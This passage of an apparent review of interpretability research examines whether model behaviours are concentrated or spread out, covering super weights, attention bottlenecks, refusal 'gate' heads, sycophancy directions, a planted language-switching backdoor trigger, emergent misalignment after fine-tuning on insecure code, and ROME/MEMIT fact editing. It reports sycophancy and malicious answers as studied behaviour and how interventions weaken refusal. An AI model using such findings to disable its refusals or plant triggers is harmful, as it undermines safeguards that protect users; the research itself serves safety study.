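| Random weights in the same MLP matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| A low-rank update to those matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to the original one:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. Every entry of W can change, but the changes have to follow a few shared patterns.

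The sensitivity of super weights explains the collapse better than the lack of coordination that Subramanian and colleagues blame. A super weight multiplies a very large activation, so a training step that would be harmless elsewhere changes the output a lot, and on every text. All the runs used the same learning rate, so smaller steps might have avoided the collapse. Subramanian and colleagues argue that coordination is lacking because each trained weight moves while the rest of its row and column stays fixed, but this is also true of the random weights, and training those helped.

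It's also doubtful that most of the weights labelled "super weights" really are super weights. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. The training paper's methods section describes choosing the largest weights, but its limitations section describes choosing those that cause activation spikes. Choosing by spikes can't account for thousands of weights, since only 58 positions ever caused the largest spikes in 1,000 text samples. The result for random weights comes from a single training run. Still, the experiment is a clear reason not to assume that the weights whose removal does the most damage are the best ones to train.

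Other weights can take over the function of a super weight. The LessWrong post *superweight damage repair in olmo 1b utilizing a single row* describes an experiment in which zeroing one of OLMo-1B's two super weights raised perplexity from 17 to 2,884. Training a correction to the matrix row that had contained the weight brought perplexity back down to 25 after 400 steps. That row determines what the MLP block adds to one coordinate of the residual stream, so the correction made other neurons write to the same coordinate. The correction barely resembled the original row, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made it work much worse. This was one small experiment, but it shows that a function that depended on one weight can return in a more distributed form.

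### Does sharing keys and values create bottlenecks?

Super weights and super experts support a model's general ability to process text. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) claims that some large models also have bottlenecks for particular tasks, which would be more useful to someone editing a model. The paper attributes these bottlenecks to grouped query attention, a design that many recent models use to save memory.

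In a standard transformer, each attention head i computes three things for every position: a query (what the position is looking for), a key (what it offers for matching) and a value (what it passes on if another position attends to it). The head's output is

softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of each query. With grouped query attention, every head keeps its own queries but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group g:

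softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, each shared by six query heads. Removing one key-value head therefore disables six query heads. This sharing could turn a distributed circuit into a bottleneck, because query heads that might otherwise back one another up would fail together.

Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention, with three Pythia models, which don't. The measure was the number of removals needed for 80% damage:

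| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recalling facts that the model knows | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Recalling facts that all three models in the family know | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

(Pythia-160M couldn't continue repeated sequences to begin with, so its result there means little.)

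Each removal takes out much more of a Qwen model than of a Pythia model, so the difference between them may be smaller than it looks. Removing one of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads disables only that head, while removing one of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 56 key-value heads disables half of a layer's attention.

Much of the difference disappears if we count silenced query heads instead. On the Mary and John sentences, the Qwen models lose six or seven query heads, while the Pythia models lose two to five. On repeated sequences, six removals could silence as many as 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in the 7B model, more than the 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. The factual recall results still favour Venkatesh's claim in most cases, but only four removals were needed in Pythia-6.9B for the facts it could recall.

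The Pythia counts may also be too high. In Xu's work on Pythia 1B, only three removals caused most of the damage on repeated sequences, so a better ranking of heads might have lowered the count of 22 for Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-160M has 144 heads and needed 135 removals for factual recall, so the ranking probably didn't place the heads that matter near the top.

Any remaining difference might not come from the attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training methods and tokenization. The prompts differed too. The Qwen models answered factual questions, while the Pythia models completed sentences. A fair test would require training two models that differ only in whether they use grouped query attention.

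In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) offer weak support from a related design, in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector. In a model with 114 million weights, all five induction heads they detected were in layer 12. But they had no matching model without the compression for comparison. They also identified the heads by their attention patterns, so the five might be able to replace one another.

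Venkatesh's paper is inconsistent about the smallest Qwen model. One passage gives the number of removals needed to break factual recall as eight, while the table and another passage give it as one. This affects Venkatesh's claim that the circuit changes abruptly between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, from one that takes eight removals to break to one with a single bottleneck. If the table is right, both models need only one removal, and only the layer changes.

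### The collapse at layer 0

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical component for factual recall is in the first layer, layer 0. Removing it cut accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model. Venkatesh attributes these figures in one place to removing a single key-value head, and in another to removing all the attention in layer 0.

Every later layer works on what the first one produces, so a bottleneck in layer 0 could be essential to factual recall without being specific to facts. The Mary and John results make this more likely. In both models, the most important heads for that task belong to the same key-value head of layer 0 as the most important head for factual recall, even though tracking names in a sentence and recalling a fact have little in common apart from reading the prompt.

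Research on other models also suggests that early attention does general processing of the input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-2's weights to show that its first attention layer favours nearby, related tokens, which helps join fragments into words. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), switching off attention in the first third of a Falcon model's layers reduced its score on MMLU, a four-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 56.8% to 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

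Joining word fragments can't be the whole explanation for Qwen's collapse, because Venkatesh kept only names that are single tokens. Early attention also does much less with whole words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), copying the output of layer 1 attention from one prompt into another moved the model's later state 50.8% of the way towards the first prompt when the tokens were fragments of one word, but only 6.2% when they were two separate words. So the layer-0 component in Qwen may have another general function that nobody has identified.

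Some of the damage may also come from the ablation itself. Removing the top component for the Mary and John sentences lowered the logit difference by 175% in the 1.5B model, so the wrong name then had the higher logit. Losing only the information about the names should bring the difference to about zero. Venkatesh replaced the values with zeros, which Li and Janson showed can do considerable harm beyond the loss of information.

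As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from middle layers, which caused no damage. This shows that location matters, but not that the component is specific to the task. Venkatesh didn't report perplexity on ordinary text or scores on any unrelated task after removing the layer-0 component, and either would help settle the question. If the damaged model could still write fluent text and do arithmetic, the component would be a promising target for editing, but if the model produced gibberish, the component would be in the same category as a super weight.

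### Do different tasks use different circuits?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the missing test to six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the Mary and John sentences, in five models with two to four billion weights. For each prompt, Li and Subramani estimated how much every component mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap for a task is

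(accuracy lost by removing its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits)

A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit is no more important to it than a circuit found for something else. They used two methods of estimating importance, and compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of individual MLP neurons:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
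|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Share of each prompt's circuit that recurs across the task, first method | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Share that recurs, second method | 78.4% | 4.5% |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds. But the circuits weren't specific to one task, mainly because they shared so many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without using the same neurons.

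Even components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's were seldom specific to that task, since removing them usually hurt other tasks about as much. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The overlap depends partly on the method used to find the circuits. The two methods often identified different components as important, and their circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's circuits for two different tasks. A method that tends to give MLP blocks high scores will include them in every circuit. But the specificity gap was only slightly larger with the second method, so this bias can't explain the whole result.

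Neurons look more promising for editing. Removing a task's recurring neurons did much more damage to that task than removing another task's, except on the Mary and John sentences, where it made no difference. Attention heads perform most of the computation for those sentences, at least in GPT-2 small. One risk of editing neurons is that only a small share of them recur, so an edit based on one set of prompts may miss the neurons that matter for others.

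These neuron circuits, however, are far larger than a single critical component. The models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons each, so the top 10% for one prompt is at least 23,000 neurons. If about 4% of those recur, a typical task's circuit has roughly one to three thousand neurons. The experiments removed them all at once, so we don't know whether a few of them account for most of the effect. Shilov and colleagues' six "an" neurons show that a group can be that small, and the true/false verdicts in four other models depended heavily on one or two neurons.

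## Are refusal, sycophancy and trigger-phrase behaviour concentrated or spread out?

The circuits mapped so far mostly handle names, grammar and facts. Safety researchers care more about broader behaviours, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, flatters its users, obeys a hidden trigger phrase or turns malicious after narrow training. In the models researchers have examined, each of these behaviours has some concentrated part, but that part is usually a starting signal or a compact representation, and much of the behaviour remains without it. The exception is the trigger phrase, whose effect passes through a single token position. However, everything else the model needs to choose its next word also passes through that position.

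### Refusal: a local trigger with distributed carriers

A model can recognise a sensitive topic without refusing to discuss it. In four models studied in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), simple classifiers could identify politically sensitive prompts from mid-layer activations with 94% to 99% accuracy. One of those models answered 88% of the prompts accurately while another produced propaganda for 94% of them, so something after the recognition step must determine the response.

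Frank examined attention heads in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts about Chinese political censorship or harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart. In each model, Frank identified one middle-layer head as a gate that starts a cascade and several later heads as amplifiers that strengthen the push towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends to the politically sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position.

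Ranking heads by their direct effect on the output would miss this gate, because it supplies less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal and 291 of the model's 1,152 heads have a larger direct effect. Frank found it by swapping activations between each sensitive prompt and its harmless counterpart. Replacing the gate's activation on the sensitive prompt with the one from the harmless prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts, measured by how likely the model is to produce the harmless prompt's continuation. The opposite swap had an effect of 0.34%. These effects are small, but the gate had the strongest combined effect of the ten heads tested this way. The corresponding figures were 3.4% and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, and 8.5% and 1.3% in Gemma-2-2B.

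Removing the gate also weakened the direct contributions of most of the later heads Frank tested (five of six in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma).

A toy example shows how a head can have a larger effect than its direct contribution. Suppose a gate head adds 0.04 to the score for refusing, and eight later heads add 0.5 each, for a total of 4.04. If a tenth of each later head's output depends on the gate, removing the gate reduces each contribution to 0.45 and the total to 3.6. The loss of 0.44 is eleven times what the gate adds directly, but only 11% of the total. If the later heads' output depended entirely on the gate, the total would fall to 0 and the gate would be a bottleneck.

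The real gates are much closer to the partial case. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank removed the gate. In a separate test with human raters, refusals fell from 33 of 33 to 32. Removing a group of heads within one layer left 30 of 33, a drop that could be due to chance. Refusals fell below half only when Frank intervened on heads in several layers at once, and Gemma still refused 29 of 30 requests even after a broad intervention.

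"Gate" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the circuit mostly works without that head. The head contributes early to a distributed circuit, and the later heads must get much of their signal from elsewhere. MLP blocks are one possible source. They supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B, and Frank hasn't yet broken down their contribution.

The evidence about refusal from Qwen3-8B is also mostly indirect. The model refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen. The measurements mostly describe small shifts in the probability of particular text, so they can't show how many refusals depend on the gate.

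### Sycophancy: compact directions without dedicated heads

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested whether it is one behaviour or several. They wrote 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on the model, and ran Gemma-2-9B-it on each with different background instructions. One set was neutral, and the others gave the model one of three personalities: warm and eager for harmony, flattering and eager for approval, or anxious to avoid conflict.

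The answers looked alike, and AI judges that read only the text identified the personality about 58% of the time. But a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could tell the three modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

Jain and colleagues then ablated 96 attention heads, one at a time. For 26 of them, removing the head disrupted the warm mode more than the other two. No head was selective for the flattering or the conflict-avoiding mode. The flattering mode nevertheless had the most compact representation. Adding its average shift along eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change that the flattering instructions caused. The same procedure reproduced 86% of the change for the warm mode and 40% for the conflict-avoiding mode.

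These results are compatible because many heads can write to the same direction, as in the sum circuit. If general-purpose heads write along one direction when the prompt elicits flattery and along another when it elicits warmth, flattery has a compact representation but no dedicated head. Conversely, a mode can have specialised heads but no compact representation if those heads write along many different directions.

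Even the compact directions aren't a bottleneck. Jain and colleagues removed them from runs with the personality instructions in place and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from zeroing the whole layer. Removing the flattering mode's directions at layer 22 had 0.8% of the effect of zeroing the layer, and no mode's directions exceeded 7%. The researchers conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly.

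Two features of the test make the figures smaller than they might otherwise be. The intervention changed only the last token at one layer, so later layers could retrieve the personality instructions again from earlier in the prompt. The comparison was also very destructive, because zeroing a whole layer removes much more than information about sycophancy.

The 26 specialised heads are specific to one mode but far from critical to it, unlike the layer-0 attention component in Qwen2.5, which was critical but probably not specific. Removing all the most important heads together caused less than 5% of the disruption caused by removing the layer. Some pairs compensated for each other, while removing one pair in layer 22 did much more damage than removing either head alone. An edit to these heads might leave the other modes intact, but it would probably leave most of the warm mode intact too.

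"No dedicated head" also applies only to the 96 heads examined, which came from six of the model's 42 layers, so specialised heads for the other modes could exist elsewhere. And since the personalities came from explicit instructions, some of the 26 heads may respond to those instructions rather than to the sycophancy a model shows unprompted. However, the classifier still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy when only the situation suggested them.

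### Trigger phrases: one position, many components

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only after a particular trigger. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model trained on English and French, planted a harmless one that makes the model switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works. It measures the switch as the average score of French words minus the average score of English words.

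The phrase takes up nine tokens at the end of the prompt. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about it into the residual stream at the last token. This step is spread across many heads. Restoring any one head's clean output in a corrupted run recovered no more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest heads together account for 20% to 25%. The signal then stays at the last token through the middle layers. The last MLP block converts it into higher scores for French words, and restoring that block's output alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

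The phrase usually works with its words in a different order. The switch occurred at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders and 70% of the time in the sixth. Scrambling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, usually prevented the switch. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads assemble different words and that the heads' contributions add up.

To test whether the whole effect passes through the last position, they replaced the residual stream there with its value from a corrupted run, one layer at a time. This removed essentially the whole effect at every layer. When the corruption was random noise, the French score fell even below its corrupted baseline. When they used a gentler corruption, replacing the phrase with ordinary English words, about 95% of the effect disappeared at the three layers they checked.

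How much this tells us depends on the layer:

- **In the first layers,** the last position holds the final token of the phrase, so corrupting it damages the phrase itself.
- **In the middle layers,** the result is informative. The earlier tokens of the phrase are still there for later heads to read, but the model evidently doesn't rebuild the signal from them.
- **After the last layer,** the result is guaranteed, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone.

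The trigger therefore has a bottleneck if a token position counts as a unit, but not necessarily if the units are heads or MLP blocks. The bottleneck also isn't specific to the trigger. The residual stream at that position, a vector of 4,096 numbers, holds whatever information the model has extracted from the whole prompt, and corrupting it can make the output nonsensical. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure how much this corruption harms the model's ordinary French.

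A more precise edit would target only the directions that carry the trigger. Some evidence suggests they are separate from ordinary French. In layers 17 to 26, classifiers trained to recognise French label the triggered text as English, even though the trigger signal is present and the model is about to switch to French. But nobody has isolated those directions yet. Ordinary French has no stable direction in most of these layers, so it is hard to say how separate the two are. By the last MLP block, the model processes the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way, so an edit there would probably affect both.

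### Emergent misalignment: a small cause with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and with only small changes to the weights.

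The smallest of these is a rank-one adapter, a low-rank update built from just two vectors:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

With a rank-one adapter, a matrix W produces Wu + (a · u)b for an input u. If W is the last matrix of an MLP block, the adapter only makes the block add more or less of one direction, b, to the residual stream. Adding a rank-one adapter to a single such matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

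The misalignment depends on the later layers as well as that matrix, because one direction can't contain a plan for a scam or an argument for dictatorship. The later layers must already be able to turn b into such text, and the adapter only triggers this ability. The trigger is small and in one place, but the ability is spread across more of the model.

The location of the change is also partly arbitrary. The 2025 forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* describes training adapters of rank 4 and 32 on one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at a time. Training layer 21 or 41 produced strong misalignment, layer 31 a moderate amount, and layer 51 almost none. Adding each adapter's average effect to the original model as a fixed vector reproduced some of the misalignment, but made the answers less coherent than the adapter did.

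#### Small updates can spread further than large ones

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank of adapters that they trained on insecure code. These adapters covered every layer of Qwen2.5-32B, so rank one here means one extra direction per matrix:

| Training method | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% |
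| Adapter, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights trained | 0.3% |

The proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the model's existing representation of a malicious character, which also affects everything else the model writes. With more capacity, training can build a separate circuit for insecure code.

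This pattern depends on the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were broadly misaligned. They then kept only the largest components of that weight change and gradually added back the rest. The misalignment also returned gradually, which suggests that this update was spread over many directions. Similar broad misbehaviour can come from either a compact update or a distributed one.

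#### Removing it from the finished model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) has the clearest evidence that the representation exists before the harmful training. Nadaf ran identical answers through the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, and the directions for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped heavily.

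Adding these directions to the unmodified model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions had almost no effect. However, blocking these directions also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice.

Blocking the directions only after fine-tuning was much less effective, removing 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three edits to the finished weights, and none removed the behaviour. After one of them, adding the same small amount of the directions as before brought the misalignment back. All three edits used the same method to translate directions in the residual stream into weights, so a different method might work better.

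Drake and Eberstadt were more successful with the model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction in one band of layers lowered the rate from 21% to 10%. Removing it in every layer lowered the rate to 3% but made the answers less coherent.

They also found that the directions for different kinds of training data were mostly distinct. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that three separately trained models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 out of 1. Part of the disagreement may come from how similarity was measured. The financial and sports directions in Drake and Eberstadt's models had a similarity of 0.57, but it fell to 0.04 once they corrected for the tendency of all activations in a model to point in similar directions.

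#### Shared heads and several directions

At the level of heads, emergent misalignment looks more concentrated than refusal does. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads by how far each pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced:

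| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads evidently matter a lot, but none of the models returned to normal. The heads may also be passing on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. If so, restoring the heads' weights would achieve less than replacing their outputs. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

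The evidence from larger models is about directions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o that was active in every misaligned version they examined. Steering the original model along this direction caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models the opposite way suppressed it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that strengthening a different direction, associated with the normal assistant character, brought the misalignment score below 1%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B along an honesty direction cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

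Several directions can counteract the misalignment, which is useful for controlling it but doesn't show that the model stores it in any of them. Pushing hard enough along one direction can outweigh a signal that arrives by another route.

The phenomenon may also be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that changes in the adapters did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. If that is right, some of the differences between these studies may come from their datasets rather than from the models' circuits.

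### Easier to start than to stop

These behaviours can be compared by asking what happens when researchers insert the most concentrated part they have found, and what happens when they remove it:

| Behaviour and model | Part | Inserted | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Phi-4-mini | Gate head | Shifts text probabilities by 3.3% of the gap between prompts | 32 of 33 refusals remain |
| Flattery, Gemma-2-9B | Eight directions | Reproduces 98% of the change | Has 0.8% of the effect of zeroing the layer |
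| Switch to French, Gaperon-8B | Last token position | Restores the effect once the early heads have done their work | Removes about 95% of the effect |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | Persona directions | Makes up to 45.4% of answers misaligned | Removes 36% of the misalignment |

Flattery and emergent misalignment are much easier to start from one place in the model than to stop there. An OR gate with redundant inputs behaves the same way, because any one input can turn it on but all of them must be off to turn it off. Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, because an inserted signal can be stronger than anything the model produces by itself. At the highest usable dose of the inserted signal, Nadaf's unmodified model gave more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned one. Either way, causing a behaviour with a small intervention is poor evidence that an equally small one will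 remove it.

Most of the detailed results come from models with 2 to 14 billion weights, and some clearly depend on model size. Drake and Eberstadt found the peak at rank one in the 32-billion-weight model but not in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and the strongest single-head effect was weaker in the larger model of every pair. This may mean that refusal becomes more distributed as models grow, or only that each head is a smaller part of a larger model. Frank ran only a preliminary screen on the larger models, so we don't know whether they have the same gate-and-amplifier structure.

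How a behaviour got into the model may matter as much as the model's size. Gaperon's trigger was part of its original training and has a harmless effect that is easy to measure. A trigger added by fine-tuning, or one that leads to harmful actions, might depend on a quite different circuit. The sycophancy results come from a single model. Intervening across many heads greatly reduced refusal in Phi-4-mini but hardly affected it in Gemma-2-2B, a model of similar size. An editor would therefore have to repeat the tests on the model in question, with the behaviour as it occurs there.

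## How can editing one layer change a fact that many layers compute?

An edit to a single MLP matrix can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even if many layers help it recall that the tower is in Paris. All the layers add to the same residual stream, so one layer can write a signal strong enough to outweigh the rest. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the two best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, work largely this way and leave the old fact in the model. This would help explain why their edits still work when a prompt is reworded but often don't carry over to related facts.

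### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, chose where to edit by causal tracing, a type of denoising. For example, the prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they use the same prompt but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which removes most of the information about the subject. They then restore the clean value of one activation, at one layer and one token. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's indirect effect.

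The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected where the model is about to answer, but the effect in the middle layers at the subject's name was a new discovery.

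Meng and colleagues then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs at the subject's last token. The MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. But they had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's MLP output did almost nothing. So the experiment that led to single-layer editing already suggested that the information accumulates over several layers.

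They hypothesized that each middle MLP block recalls some properties of the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the sum of the blocks' outputs to the end of the prompt. Since only the sum would matter, they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, and tested this by trying to write a new fact into just one.

### An MLP block as a memory

The last matrix of an MLP block, W, maps the activations of the block's neurons, k, to the block's output, Wk. One can think of k as a key that identifies the subject, and of Wk as the value the block recalls for it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads.) One matrix can store many such pairs approximately, meaning that Wk is close to the right value for each key.

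ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the value for one key. To find the key k\* for the Eiffel Tower, it places each of 50 short random texts before the name and averages the neuron values at the name's last token. The last token isn't always the right one. When GPT-2 XL recalled who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows".

The next step, which doesn't change any weights yet, is to find the desired value v\*. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

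The last step is to find a new matrix W′ that gives W′k\* = v\* and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. If training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ. The new matrix must minimise the same error while meeting the condition W′k\* = v\*. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the condition by adding a term with an unknown vector Λ:

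W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Substituting this into W′k\* = v\* gives Λ, and the complete edit is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added matrix has rank one, like the smallest adapters that cause emergent misalignment. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity may reveal which layer someone has edited.

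### What happens to other subjects?

For any other key k, the block's output changes by s × (v\* − Wk\*), where

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Every subject therefore receives the same shift, multiplied by its own share s. For the edited subject, s = 1.

For a two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix, and let the first number in each value stand for Paris and the second for Rome. The original matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), so its value is (2, 0). The edit should change this value to (0, 2), a shift of (−2, 2).

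| Subject | Key | Value before | Share of the shift | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 2) |
| An unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

The unrelated subject's key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit doesn't affect it. The Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the shift, which is enough for the model to place the Louvre in Rome too.

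The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions the existing keys use most. Using it reduces this kind of damage because the edit then changes the outputs for common keys less and those for rare keys more. Suppose the edited key is (1, 1), and the first coordinate has nine times the weight of the second in C. A subject with the key (1, 0) then receives 0.1 of the shift, instead of the 0.5 it would get if C were the identity. A subject with the key (0, 1) receives 0.9 instead of 0.5, but few subjects have such keys.

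On CounterFact, with one edit made at a time in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit.

### Spreading the change over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to thousands of facts. Its version, MEMIT, edits a range of MLP blocks (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

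It first finds the vector z that the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers. Then it edits the layers in order. If h is the current state after layer 8, the edit to layer l aims to add

(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

Suppose the stream has to move by 6. The target for layer 3 is a sixth of that, which is 1. The target for layer 4 is a fifth of the remaining 5, which is again 1, and so on up to layer 8, where the target is all that is left. MEMIT recalculates h after each edit because a change to one layer affects all the later ones. If the edit to an earlier layer falls short, the later targets increase to make up the difference.

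Within each layer, MEMIT inserts all the new facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the shift each new key needs in that layer, and C₀ represents the existing keys. ROME enforces the exact new value, while MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. For a single fact with the same C₀ and the same shift, MEMIT's change to a layer is ROME's change multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*, so the layer's output for that key always moves by less than the full shift.

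MEMIT does much better than ROME when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% on rephrased prompts and 73.7% on neighbouring subjects. ROME, which inserted the same facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three and had begun to deteriorate by the 32nd edit. MEMIT spreads each edit across six layers because smaller changes to each layer tend to do less damage. Its success doesn't show that each of those layers held a copy of the old fact.

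### How many layers does a fact need?

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before a model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", whose answer is "German".

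They first looked for the layer after which the name needs no more processing. To find it, they copied the name's state after one layer into all the later layers, so that these could add nothing to it, and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer at which it did was on average 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

Next they looked for layers that the name could skip. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel and saved the activations. Then they passed Merkel's initial vectors directly to the latest layer that still led to "German", while the skipped layers held the Gates activations. They made the longest possible jump again from that layer's output, and continued until the name needed no more processing. In their illustration, the first jump reaches layer 4 and the second reaches layer 8.

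The resulting paths had a mean length of 5.9 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, including the initial embedding. On average, then, the name passed through about five of Llama's 32 layers and seven of Qwen's 36. A third of the Llama paths and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

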